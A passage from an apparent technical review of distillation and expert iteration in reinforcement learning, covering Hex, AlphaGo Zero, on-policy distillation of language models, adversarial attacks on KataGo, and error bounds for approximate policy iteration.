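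In one experiment in the same paper, a student continually copied the best version so far of a DQN that was still learning. The student's scores were much steadier than the DQN's and similar or equal to the best version's. The student never influenced the DQN, so the two did not form a loop, and all the progress came from Q-learning.

Anthony and colleagues describe the speed of expert iteration in terms of how far the teacher is ahead of the student and how closely the new student approaches the teacher. Suppose a search adds 200 Elo points and copying loses 50 of them, so the round gains 150. If the search's advantage later shrinks to 50 points and copying still loses 50, the student stops improving even though the teacher is still better.

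### Copying the move or the whole search

A tree search produces a chosen move and a count of visits to every move, and the student can train on either. Anthony and colleagues compared the two on the same 100,000 Hex positions, with 10,000 simulations for each. One network learned to predict the chosen move, and the other learned to match the share of visits each move received.

The networks predicted the search's choice almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the move-trained network and 47.7% for the visit-trained one. Yet the visit-trained network was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. Both networks played their most likely move in these games, so the difference did not come from one playing more randomly.

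The likely reason is that the two networks made different mistakes. Suppose the search gives two moves 51% and 49% of the visits in one position, and 99% and 1% in another. In both positions, the student gives the wrong move a probability of 0.6 and the search's choice 0.4.

| Visits in the search | Loss when copying the chosen move | KL divergence from the visit shares |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.92 | 0.02 |
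| 99% and 1% | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Training the student to copy the chosen move penalizes both mistakes equally, while training it to copy the visit counts penalizes the second far more. The second mistake is probably the one that loses games. A count of prediction errors can't capture this difference because it weights both mistakes equally.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) builds this idea into the loss by multiplying each mistake by the action gap, the difference in Q-value between the best action and the chosen one. If the student cannot be right everywhere, it then accepts mistakes in the positions where a mistake loses the least value. Visit shares are only a rough substitute for the action gap, because they also depend on the network's prior and the length of the search. The Hex result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it,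 because visit counts also rank the moves that the search did not choose, and this extra information is useful when the student later guides another search.

Rusu and colleagues faced a similar choice with teachers that output Q-values. They tried copying the best action, copying the Q-values themselves, and copying probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), with τ = 0.01. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, and its score is given as a percentage of the teacher's.

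| Game | Q-values | Best action | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34 | 78 | 95 |
| Freeway | 99 | 101 | 104 |
| Pong | 94 | 95 | 101 |
| Q*bert | 122 | 148 | 155 |

Copying the Q-values did worst in every game, even though training reduced the squared error. A student can reverse the order of two actions worth 10.00 and 10.01 with negligible error. A softmax with temperature τ = 0.01 gives the same two actions probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, so the student has a clear preference to learn. Copying only the best action treats a near-tie as a certainty, so it can amplify noise in the teacher's values.

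### Whose positions to copy

A student that trains only on the teacher's positions may play badly in the positions its own moves lead to, which is the problem DAgger addresses. For the Hex batches that produced the 120-point gain, Anthony and colleagues took one position from each game so that the positions would not be nearly identical. Letting the student play the games was also faster than letting the search play them.

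The final network won 87 of its 162 games against the search. With so few games, its true winning rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 61%, so the result shows that the two were roughly equal but not that the network was better. Overall, projection had lost very little of the search's playing strength. After the first batch, the network still mispredicted nearly half of the search's moves, so exact agreement was evidently not necessary for playing well. Anthony and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Guo and colleagues on Atari games was less successful. It copied only the search's chosen moves, and fell well short of its teacher even with 800,000 of them.

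Training on the student's own positions isn't always necessary either. Rusu and colleagues collected all their data from the teacher's play. The teacher made a random move 5% of the time, which led it into more varied situations. Each student in the single-game experiments trained on 500 hours of play.

The choice of positions also affects the projection. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) explain in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* that if the network can match the teacher everywhere, it hardly matters how much weight each state gets, as long as none gets zero. If it can't, moving closer to the teacher in one state may mean moving away in another, and the weights determine which state the network matches more closely. Training on the student's own positions devotes the network's limited capacity to the kinds of positions the student will face.

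### Forward and reverse KL

When the student cannot match the teacher, the order of the two policies in the KL divergence determines which differences training penalizes most. The forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), averages over the teacher's actions, so it becomes very large if the student almost never takes an action that the teacher often takes. The reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), averages over the student's actions, so it becomes very large if the student often takes an action that the teacher almost never takes.

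Suppose a car is heading for a tree. The teacher steers around it on the left 40% of the time and on the right 60% of the time. On a scale where −1 is left and +1 is right, its choices form two narrow bell curves centred on those two values, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The car hits the tree at any value between −0.5 and 0.5. The student can represent only a single bell curve.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hits the tree |
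|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve centred at 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 38% |
| Narrow curve on the right | 19.3 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Narrow curve on the left | 29.3 | 0.9 | 0.6% |

The wide curve has the lowest forward KL of any single bell curve because it has the same mean and variance as the teacher. But a student that samples from it drives into the tree more than a third of the time, which the teacher almost never does. The narrow curve on the right has a lower reverse KL than the wide one.

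*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when the teacher's peaks don't overlap, a student that copies one peak exactly has a reverse KL of −log w, where w is that peak's share of the teacher's probability. Here the reverse KL is −log 0.6, or 0.51, for the right peak and −log 0.4, or 0.92, for the left. It includes no separate penalty for leaving out the other peak, so the student loses variety and may get stuck at the smaller peak if training starts near it.

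Chan and colleagues studied both directions of the KL divergence with a teacher whose probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/τ). They prove that reducing the reverse KL improves the policy under weaker conditions, and they give a counterexample in which reducing the forward KL makes it worse. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee uses the forward KL, but it doesn't conflict with this result because their teacher is built differently, by reweighting the old policy.

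Chan and colleagues found that with continuous actions, such as steering, the forward KL led to more exploration than the reverse KL but sometimes to a worse final policy. They found no significant difference with discrete actions or on a set of standard benchmarks. One reason for the discrete result may be that a network choosing among discrete moves can give high probability to two of them and low probability to everything in between. Rusu and colleagues used the forward KL in games with discrete moves, as did Anthony and colleagues.

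### On-policy distillation of language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, its action is the next token, and its policy is the probability it gives to each possible token. A student trained only on the teacher's answers encounters distribution shift as soon as it writes something the teacher would not have.

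*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) treats distillation as imitation learning with a teacher available on request, as in DAgger.

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. At every token of that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of these points.
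4. The updated student writes the next answers, and the procedure repeats.

The repetition here does not make the teacher any better. It is a separate, fixed model, so this is compression with the states drawn from the student. (A model can also serve as its own teacher if it receives extra information, which a later section covers.)

In the experiments, the teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, the students improved about twice as much as they did with older distillation methods. In summarisation, on-policy training on 5% of the documents without reference summaries worked better than ordinary distillation on the whole dataset with reference summaries. The students had already trained on example answers, because the teacher's feedback is of little use if the student writes nonsense.

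The best direction of the KL loss depended on the task. Reverse KL was much better for following general instructions, while forward KL did well on arithmetic. In summarisation, losses closer to reverse KL gave better but less varied summaries when the student sampled its words at random. The choice of loss made little difference when the student always output the most likely word.

The problem of several peaks returns with whole answers. A teacher may prove a theorem by induction half of the time and by contradiction the other half. A small student that tries to cover both may start with one method and continue with the other. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore trained students with reverse KL in *MiniLLM*. This loss is easy to estimate from the student's own text. Each token the student wrote contributes log(student's probability / teacher's probability). If the student gave the token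 a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the contribution is 2.3. If the teacher gave it 0.8 instead, the contribution is −0.5. Summing the contributions in each answer and averaging over the student's answers gives exactly the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers.

A teacher can assign high probability to bad text. Gu and colleagues found that small students sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher rated as highly probable. The original loss also favoured short answers, to the point where students wrote nothing. The team corrected for length and gave the teacher's probabilities a 20% weight in choosing each training token.

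### When a better teacher doesn't help

On-policy distillation is now common in training large models, but a teacher that scores higher than the student can still fail to improve it. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B are models from the same family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning.

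| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | higher | student closed over 80% of the gap |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | higher | no improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | much lower | student lost its gains from reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | slightly higher | student fell to about the same level |

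The last row is the most surprising because the student got worse by copying a better model. The loss trains the student only to match the teacher's choice of tokens and does not reward correct answers. On the student's texts, the two R1-Distill models apparently made nearly the same choices, so the smaller model could not copy the larger one's advantage.

Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must offer something the student has not already learned, and that the two must reason in similar ways. They measure similarity by comparing each model's 16 most likely tokens at every point in the student's answers. In a successful run, the overlap rose from 72% to over 91%, while in the failed run it stagnated. Whether the teacher has something new to offer is harder to measure, and the researchers infer it mainly from which teachers worked.

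R1-Distill-7B failed as a teacher even though its scores separated the student's correct answers from the incorrect ones about as well as JustRL-1.5B's did. Li and colleagues suspect that the failed teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancelled out, but they have not verified this.

If the student and teacher reason too differently, starting with ordinary copying can help. In one experiment, a student trained first on 200,000 of the teacher's answers and then on its own. It ended up clearly better than a student that used on-policy distillation from the start.

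Long answers are a harder problem. Li and colleagues had the student begin a solution, then compared the teacher's accuracy in finishing it with the student's own. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable late in the run with limits of 10,000 or 15,000. In the 15,000-token run, the instability began at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

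DAgger assumes that the teacher can choose a good action in any state the student reaches. A tree search in Hex comes close, because it can apply the rules of the game in any position. A language model acting as the teacher has only its own predictions, which become less reliable as the student's text moves away from anything the teacher would have written.

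## Search as the teacher in board games

In 2017, two teams independently built the full loop of expert iteration around a tree search. Anthony and colleagues trained a program to play Hex on a 9 × 9 board. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero to play full-size Go. The Hex team estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation as their own program.

### Expert iteration, line by line

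The published algorithm has eight lines. With "student" and "teacher" in place of the paper's "apprentice" and "expert", they are:

1. Start with some student policy, which may be random.
2. Build a teacher by adding a search to the student.
3. Begin a new round.
4. Let the student play against itself and collect positions from its games.
5. Run the teacher in each of these positions and record its choice.
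6. Train a new student to predict the teacher's choices.
7. Build a new teacher by adding the search to the new student.
8. Return to line 3 until the planned number of rounds is over.

Line 5 takes most of the computing time, while line 7 takes almost none because it only replaces the network inside the search. If the algorithm skipped line 7 and kept the data from all rounds, it would be DAgger.

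The Hex program's search uses the student by adding a bonus to each move's score:

100 · p(a) / (n(a) + 1),

where p(a) is the student's probability for the move and n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. For a move with a probability of 0.5, the bonus is 50 before the first visit, 0.5 after 99 visits and 0.01 after 4,999. The student therefore decides where the search looks first, and the results of the simulations decide where it looks later.

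Anthony and colleagues measured how much line 7 contributes. They added a network to the search that had learned from plain search and, on its own, played about as well. With 10,000 simulations per move on each side, the combination won 97% of its games against plain search. Because the network made the search about half as fast, they also tested plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of its games against the original plain search. The network added about 600 Elo points, and the extra simulations added about 40.

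The network had learned only from plain search, but its suggestions were available from the first simulation, so the search could use the remaining simulations to improve on them.

### The Hex results

The team then ran the loop from this network and compared it with REINFORCE, a method that makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Expert iteration learned faster and reached a stronger policy, with little variation between its five training runs.

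Updating the teacher more often also helped. One version made 243,000 new training moves in each round and discarded the old ones. Another made 24,300 per round and trained on the latest 243,000, so it could update the teacher ten times as often for the same amount of search, and it became substantially stronger than the first. A third version, which kept all its data and enlarged the collection by 10% per round, was marginally better still.

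In a longer run, Anthony and colleagues added a second output to the network, an estimate of who would win. They trained it on the results of the student's games, because playing enough games with the teacher would have taken too long. The new teacher was much stronger, and soon the students were too. Late in training, students playing without any search comfortably beat teachers from earlier rounds.

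The final program played MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-made theorem prover to discard moves that cannot be best. The final program used 10,000 simulations per move throughout.

| MoHex's search per move | Trained program's wins |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds, with its endgame solver | 55.6% |

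MoHex took 0.2 seconds to run 10,000 simulations and the trained program took 0.3, so equal simulations gave the trained program slightly more time. In the other two matches, MoHex had more than enough extra time to offset this. The second match lasted only 162 games, so the true winning rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 67%.

MoHex 2.0 was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11 × 11 board, but Anthony and colleagues could not install it. Their program's 75.3% win rate against MoHex 1.0 corresponds to a lead of about 190 points, so they claim only that it was competitive with the best programs. It was still improving when they stopped training.

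### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability p(a) for every move and a value v between −1 and +1 that predicts the game's result for the player whose turn it is. The training loop has three parts that run at the same time.

- The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, or about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves it picks moves in proportion to their visits, which makes the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.
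- Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. Each comes with the search's visit shares t(a) and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 otherwise.
- After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays a match against the best one and replaces it if it wins clearly enough.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ t(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second is the forward KL divergence from the search's policy to the network's, plus a term that the network cannot change. The third, weighted by c = 0.0001, keeps the network's parameters θ small to prevent overfitting.

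If the player to move went on to win and the network had predicted v = 0.2, the first term is 0.64. If the visit shares were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network gave those moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second term is 0.89. Matching the visit shares exactly would lower the second term to 0.80, so it can fall by only 0.09.

The results z come from games that the search played, so AlphaGo Zero's value output learns to predict how well the teacher does from a position, whereas the Hex program's learned to predict how well the student does. AlphaGo Zero's method takes much more computation, but the search needs estimates of what strong play from a position leads to.

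Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's neural network chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the score does not isolate what the program gained by giving up human games. To measure the network's effect separately, Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. Residual layers, a design from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and the value in one network added about another 600.

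### What the network did not learn from the search

A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated the program with and without search in the same tournament. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. A gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one against the network alone.

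Distillation had still transferred a great deal. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, searched on 176 graphics processors and had a rating of 3,144. Without looking ahead, the new network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the tournament conditions. The search had five seconds per move in the tournament, while the searches that the network learned to copy had about 0.4 seconds, so the network was never trained to match the tournament search. The target also changes during training. Whenever the network improves, so does the search that uses it, so even a network that copied one search perfectly would be weaker than the next search.

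The remaining explanations concern what a network can learn. A single pass through the network does a fixed amount of calculation, but some positions require reading out a long sequence of forced moves, such as a ladder in Go, a capturing sequence that can run across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

Training also reduces the average error, but a single bad move can lose a game. A network that avoids a losing blunder on 98% of its moves would get through a 100-move game without one only about 13% of the time. A search that catches most of these blunders would change the result of most games, even if it chose the same move as the network nearly every time.

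The tournament does not show how much each of these causes contributed. The gap is not a fault in itself, since a student that equalled its teacher would have nothing left to learn from it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) rates the best human professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800, and on that scale AlphaGo Zero is superhuman only when it uses search.

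### A network trained on human games

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the three-day network on human games from an online Go server. They tested the networks on a separate collection of professional games.

| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
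| Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-trained networks were better than the human-trained network at predicting who would win, though worse at predicting professionals' moves. (This is based on the paper's figures, although one sentence in its text contradicts them about predicting winners.) When both used search, the self-trained program overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours of training.

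A program can predict human moves better than another and still play worse, because prediction accuracy measures how closely it matches human play, including the mistakes. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later more often played variations they had not known.

In DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to no longer being limited by human knowledge. Comparing it with a network trained on human games is weak evidence for this, because that network learned once from a fixed collection of games, while AlphaGo Zero had three days of repeated improvement. A fairer test would start the same repeated improvement from human games.

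AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and kept hand-made input features and playouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The match shows that a program can succeed without learning from human games, but not that human games would have held AlphaGo Zero back, since the two programs differed in more than their starting point.

### Safeguards against a bad round

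If one round of training goes wrong, the next teacher will be worse too. The two teams guarded against this in different ways, partly because Silver and colleagues had much more computation.

| | Hex program | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a new network | None | 400 games, needs over 55% |
| Untried moves at the root | Search tries every move at least once | Random noise added to the network's probabilities |
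| Positions used | One from each game | All positions |
| Data kept | Latest 243,000 moves, or everything | Latest 500,000 games |
| Start of each training round | New random parameters | Continues from the old ones |

AlphaGo Zero's test is strict. A new network exactly as strong as the old one would pass about 2% of the time, and one 35 Elo points stronger would pass about half the time. Anthony and colleagues lacked the computing power for such matches and found them unnecessary. Neither team reports training the same program with and without the test, so it is unclear how much the test helped.

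The noise addresses a problem with copying one's own search. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search never tries it, and the next network learns to ignore it too. AlphaGo Zero therefore uses

0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

at the root, where η is a random distribution that puts most of its weight on a few moves. If a move with a probability of one in a million happens to receive η = 0.2, its probability rises to 0.05, and the search will look at it. If the move turns out to be bad, the search can still reject it.

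AlphaGo Zero resigns a game when its estimated chance of winning falls below a threshold. This saves time but could hide mistaken resignations, because the rest of the game is never played. Silver and colleagues therefore disabled resignation in 10% of games and used those games to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won.

Keeping old data is a compromise. It makes the training set larger and more varied, but the older moves come from weaker teachers.

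### What people still supplied

Neither program trained on human demonstrations, reference answers or text. AlphaGo Zero did have the rules, the scoring method, and the board's shape and symmetry. The rules included the legal moves in every position and a limit of 722 moves per game.

People also made the technical choices. They took the network design from image recognition. An automatic procedure tuned the search's settings for the first run using a network from a preliminary run, then retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the first run. The program then trained without intervention.

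The input to Anthony and colleagues' Hex program marked which stones were connected to which edge of the board, and a player wins by connecting two edges. They describe the program as having no knowledge of Hex except the rules. A program can calculate these connections from the rules, but a person decided that they were worth calculating. The search also relied on the assumption that a move which is good later in a game is probably good now, which suits games where players place stones and never move them.

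### AlphaZero, MuZero and training without search

AlphaZero learned chess and shogi with the same loop, which showed that the method did not depend on anything specific to Go. The method still required a lot of compute, roughly 1.5 million chip-hours for full-size Go according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

MuZero's learned model replaced one of the remaining human inputs, the rules that the search uses to look ahead. This made the method usable for Atari games, which have no simple set of rules to give the search. MuZero still has to play the real game to generate the experience it learns from.

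Liu and Wang went further and removed the search from training altogether. Their program, QZero, has one network that predicts a Q-value for each of the 362 moves in Go. It chooses moves with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), with α = 0.081, which is the softened operator applied to a policy that initially treats all moves alike. Leaving out the discount factor, which they set to 1, training moves Q(s, a) towards

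r − Σ π(a′|s′) · [ Q(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′|s′) ],

where s′ is the next position. The sum has a minus sign because the opponent moves next, and the α term rewards varied play.

Each update looks only one move ahead, so a win or loss affects the values of earlier positions only one move at a time. At the start, almost all the targets are outputs of a random network. In three attempts, training collapsed and the network gave every move the same value. Liu and Wang then changed the method to train first on the final results of games, and the next three attempts succeeded.

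QZero trained for five months on seven graphics cards. Liu and Wang call the result comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo's network without search. They estimate QZero's rating at 2,000 to 2,100 from its rank on an online Go platform, compared with about 2,200 for AlphaGo's network and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's, both without search. The ratings come from different pools of players, so small differences between them mean little.

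QZero is evidence that a program can learn good Go from self-play without a search to copy. Liu and Wang acknowledge that it is still unclear whether search uses computation more efficiently. AlphaGo Zero's network was about 1,000 points stronger than QZero's, but it was also deeper and trained with far more computation. QZero was still improving when they tested it.

### Restarting games where mistakes occurred

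AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position. A strong program already handles most of the positions that follow, so it learns little from much of its practice. KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, starts some of its games from altered positions. Go-Exploit starts from old positions picked at random, and a later method by Tsai and colleagues picks the ones the program misjudged.

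The measure of misjudgement is regret, which is roughly the average of (V − z)² from a position to the end of the game. V is the search's value for the move it chose, and z is the game's result, with −1 for a loss. If the program loses, a position it valued at +0.8 contributes a squared error of 3.24 to the average, while one it valued at −0.9 contributes 0.01.

1. After each game, an extra output of the network ranks all the positions in the game and in its search trees by their likely regret.
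2. The top position enters a store of 100 positions if its regret is high enough.
3. Half of the new games start from the store. A position's chance of selection is proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so twice the regret makes selection 1,024 times as likely.
4. After each replay, the program updates the position's regret. A position it has learned to judge gradually drops out.

Tsai and colleagues trained small networks on 9 × 9 Go, 10 × 10 Othello and 11 × 11 Hex, with two runs per game. Their method finished 76, 70 and 84 Elo points ahead of AlphaZero, an expected score of about 61% on average. For a larger network that was already strong at 9 × 9 Go, forty more rounds of training with their method raised the win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training reached 70.2% and Go-Exploit 69.2%.

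The average regret of positions in the store fell from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go, and by a little under a quarter in Othello and Hex. Tsai and colleagues take this as a sign that the program corrects its mistakes. Some of the fall would happen anyway, because positions enter the store after unusually bad results and the next result is likely to be more ordinary, so the match results are better evidence. In a preliminary test, the method also raised MuZero's score on Pac-Man from 3,704 to 5,166.

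### Opponents that self-play never meets

A program trained by self-play can keep misjudging a position if neither side steers its games towards that position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions in KataGo, which learns by AlphaZero-style self-play. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary learned through a modified AlphaZero loop in which it played every training game against KataGo and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

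The first adversary tricked KataGo's network, playing without search, into passing too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor scoring that KataGo had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computation. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

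| KataGo's search per move | Version | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | patched | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | patched | 95.7% |
| 4,096 simulations | original | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | original | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | original | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helps, but simulations that end before the capture all rely on the same network's mistaken evaluation.

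The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it. A person can also carry out the attack without a computer. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage.

An improvement operator, by definition, makes the policy at least as good in every state, but the training loop measures improvement only in the positions it visits and against opponents much like the current policy. AlphaGo Zero's test of new networks against old ones would not catch a weakness that both share, because neither would exploit it. The possibility of such undetected weaknesses is the main objection to calling programs trained this way superhuman without qualification.

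KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the new KataGo it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions and two more defences, training a new adversary against each defended program.

| Defence | KataGo-style program's search | New adversary's wins |
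|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network type, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, 18% of the program's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The program quickly learned to beat each adversary over 95% of the time, but the next one won with a ring that looks only slightly different to a human. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

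Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring. It led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The adversary using this attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks like KataGo's might misjudge large groups because they build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. The vision transformer connects distant parts of the board directly but had the same weakness, so that explanation is unlikely. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against an equal opponent gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions, but they do not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

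Other Go programs share KataGo's failure. Wang and colleagues report that people have used the ring attack against several other strong programs, and that another team's adversary won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 simulations.

Defending against any one attack takes little computation, so training on enough different attacks might eventually work. Finding those attacks is harder. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks with less computation, or training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy.

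## When the loop converges, oscillates or stalls

AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly during training, but repeating the loop does not guarantee steady improvement. Expert iteration is a form of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between evaluating a policy and making it greedy with respect to the resulting values. If both steps are exact, policy iteration reaches an optimal policy. If either step has errors, it can settle on a poor policy or switch between several policies forever.

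### Policy iteration without errors

A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. By the policy improvement theorem, each round of exact policy iteration makes the policy strictly better in at least one state and worse in none, unless the policy is already optimal. The loop therefore never returns to a policy it has improved on, so it reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. Bertsekas (2010) treats this result as well known in *Approximate Policy Iteration*.

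The chess exercise from the background section has four deterministic policies. Suppose the player starts by always grabbing the pawn and, in Attack, always retreating. Preparing is then worth 0, so in the first round she keeps grabbing the pawn but switches to the sacrifice in Attack. In the second round, preparing is worth 3.6, so she switches to preparing. A third round changes nothing, so the loop has converged.

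Go has far too many policies for this counting argument to be useful in practice. Each exact round also multiplies the gap to the optimal value by at most γ, which gives a more useful bound on the number of rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10, and 44 rounds bring the gap below 0.1, or 1% of that maximum. With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100, and bringing the gap below 1% of it takes up to 459 rounds. These bounds don't depend on the number of states, but each round needs exact values for every state.

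### How errors add up

Suppose the value estimates are wrong by up to ε. The greedy step may then overrate one move's next state by ε and underrate another's by ε, and so choose a move that is worse by 2γε. If the new policy makes such a mistake at every step, its total loss is 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or 2γε/(1 − γ). Each round still closes part of the gap to the optimum, but it can add this loss again:

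gap after the round ≤ γ · gap before the round + 2γε/(1 − γ).

In the long run, the gap is at most the value at which the two sides balance,

2γε / (1 − γ)².

If the loop settles on a single policy, a smaller bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) applies. The table uses ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| γ | Most a policy can earn | Bound on the long-run loss | Bound if the policy settles |
|---|---|---|---|
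| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 1.98 |

At γ = 0.99 the general bound is useless, since it limits the loss to 198 points when a policy can lose at most 100. At γ = 1, the usual choice for board games, the formula divides by zero.

The bound shows that the loss disappears as the errors do and that longer tasks need more accurate values, but not how well a particular program will play. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, notes that some problems reach the bound but experiments usually turn out better. A large bound is therefore a poor reason to expect failure.

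### Whether training covers the states that matter

In these formulas, ε is the largest error in any state, but training reduces the average error over the training data. An estimate can be badly wrong in a rare state without affecting that average much. Bounds that use the average error therefore include an extra factor, the concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often the agent might visit a state than that state appears in the training data.

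Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, compares several versions of this coefficient. One allows for every policy the agent could ever follow. Let c(i) be the smallest number such that, after i steps of any sequence of policies, no state is more than c(i) times as likely as in the training data. The coefficient is then

C = (1 − γ)² Σ (i + 1) γ^i c(i),

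where the sum runs over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose a task has 1,000 states, all equally common in training, and that it always starts in the same state and involves no chance. Any fixed sequence of actions leads to one state with certainty, so c(i) = 1,000 for every i, and C = 1,000 too. With infinitely many states, C can be infinite.

Another version, C\*, is computed over only the states that an optimal policy visits. If an optimal policy never spends more than 5% of its discounted time in any one of the 1,000 states, C\* is at most 50. C\* is 1 if the training data match the optimal policy's visits exactly, and infinite if they leave out a state that it visits.

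Scherrer suggests that someone who knows the task well could supply a suitable distribution of training states. In chess, this might be positions from master games with the moves removed. A program trained on them would not copy human moves, but it would still learn from people which positions matter.

### Full steps and small steps

Direct policy iteration replaces the old policy with the new one each round. Expert iteration does much the same when the student fully learns the teacher's choices. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) changes the policy only slightly each round.

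1. The current policy acts, and the algorithm collects the states it visits.
2. The algorithm trains a new policy to choose the best actions in those states, judged by the current policy's values.
3. It measures the new policy's average advantage over the current one.
4. If the advantage is too small, the algorithm stops.
5. Otherwise it mixes the two, following the new policy with a small probability α and the current one with probability 1 − α.

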